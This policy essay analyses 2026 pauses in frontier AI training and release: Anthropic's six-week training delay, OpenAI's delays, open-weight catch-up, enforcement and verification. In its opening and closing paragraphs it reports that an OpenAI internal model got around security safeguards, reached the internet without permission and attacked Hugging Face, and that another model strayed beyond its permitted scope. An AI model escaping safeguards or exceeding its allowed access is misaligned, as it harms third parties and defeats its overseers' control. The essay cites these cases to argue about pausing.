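OpenAI paused parts of its development in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests.

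A delay like the one to GPT-6.1 Astra harms the public less than any other kind of deployment pause, because customers keep their current models and miss only the new model's improvements. The developer loses more, because it has already paid for the training and a rival may release a better model first.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Scripps News put the delay at six weeks and reported that the company was moving technical staff to safety and security work and building computing systems to better protect its models from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve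 later ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for a legal requirement.

News organisations differed on whether Anthropic had also paused releases. Scripps News, which carried a CNN report, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Neither Axios nor the Associated Press mentioned a release pause in their reports on the announcement. CNN quoted Amodei as describing "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, which could refer to past delays rather than a continuing halt. The delay to training is certain, but the pause in releases is much less so.

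In the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic gave up about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't regard it as a disaster, but one day's rise is hard to interpret because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and its price had swung widely.

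In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety research. Six weeks is only 6 to 12 percent of that. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now postpones about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

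Amodei thought that pausing AI made little sense in 2023. Models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people effectively, so researchers couldn't have learned much about those dangers by studying those models. He may be right about that research, but firms could still have used the time to build fallbacks, and regulators could have begun recording who depended on which model, without needing more capable models.

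Amodei's essays also show how much a voluntary hold depends on the person who makes it. He chose the length of Anthropic's delay and will decide when it ends. He wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and at other times doesn't. Anthropic's customers can't plan around a voluntary promise, and its rivals have no duty to match it.

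### Rivals, downloads and detours

A government can very quickly stop a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI cut off Italy within about a day of the order, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in less than five hours. Both companies had a business to protect and an office the authorities could reach. It is much harder to keep people from using anything similar.

This is clearest with open-weight models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered, after its release, could produce sexual images of children. It was eventually taken off its official source, but copies still circulate widely. A deployment pause could stop new open-weight releases in countries that enforced it, but the models already released would remain.

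The time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading ones sets a rough limit on how long a halt can keep an ability out of reach. Suppose open-weight developers match a leading model four months after its developer finishes it. A six-month halt to its release would keep its abilities from determined users for about four months. For the last two months, it would mainly affect people who obeyed the rule or preferred a hosted service. Catching up might take longer during the halt if open-weight developers learn from leading companies' releases, since they would have less to copy.

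The gap matters less for correlated failures than for misuse, because a few thousand enthusiasts who download a model during a halt don't create a monoculture. The halt would fail to reduce the risk of correlated failures only if banks, hospitals and their software suppliers switched to the downloaded model in large numbers.

Organisations are also easier to police than individuals. Kreitmeir and Raschky pointed out that many Italian companies didn't allow VPNs or Tor on their networks, so people probably used them mainly at home on their own devices. A student could get around the block in minutes, but a bank would have had to break its own security rules, and a regulator could have asked to see the bank's records.

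A pause by one company is less effective when customers can switch to its rivals. A customer who wanted the hacking ability that got Fable 5 suspended could apparently have got it from several other models that evening. Developers could agree to pause together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A government order covering all developers would avoid that problem, at least within one country.

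American developers would still have to worry about China. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025, the publication Transformer found that the accompanying document did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Transformer argued that the omission gave American companies that wanted to race and cut corners a stronger case for doing so, and also made an international agreement more urgent. Amodei wants governments to seek an agreement, but he wrote that they must take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

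Outsiders can see whether a company has put a new model on sale, because customers have to be able to find it. An agreement to delay public releases would therefore be fairly easy to check in both countries. Outsiders can't easily see whether a company is training a model or whether its staff are using an unreleased one. The agreement would also leave each side free to use its newest models internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.
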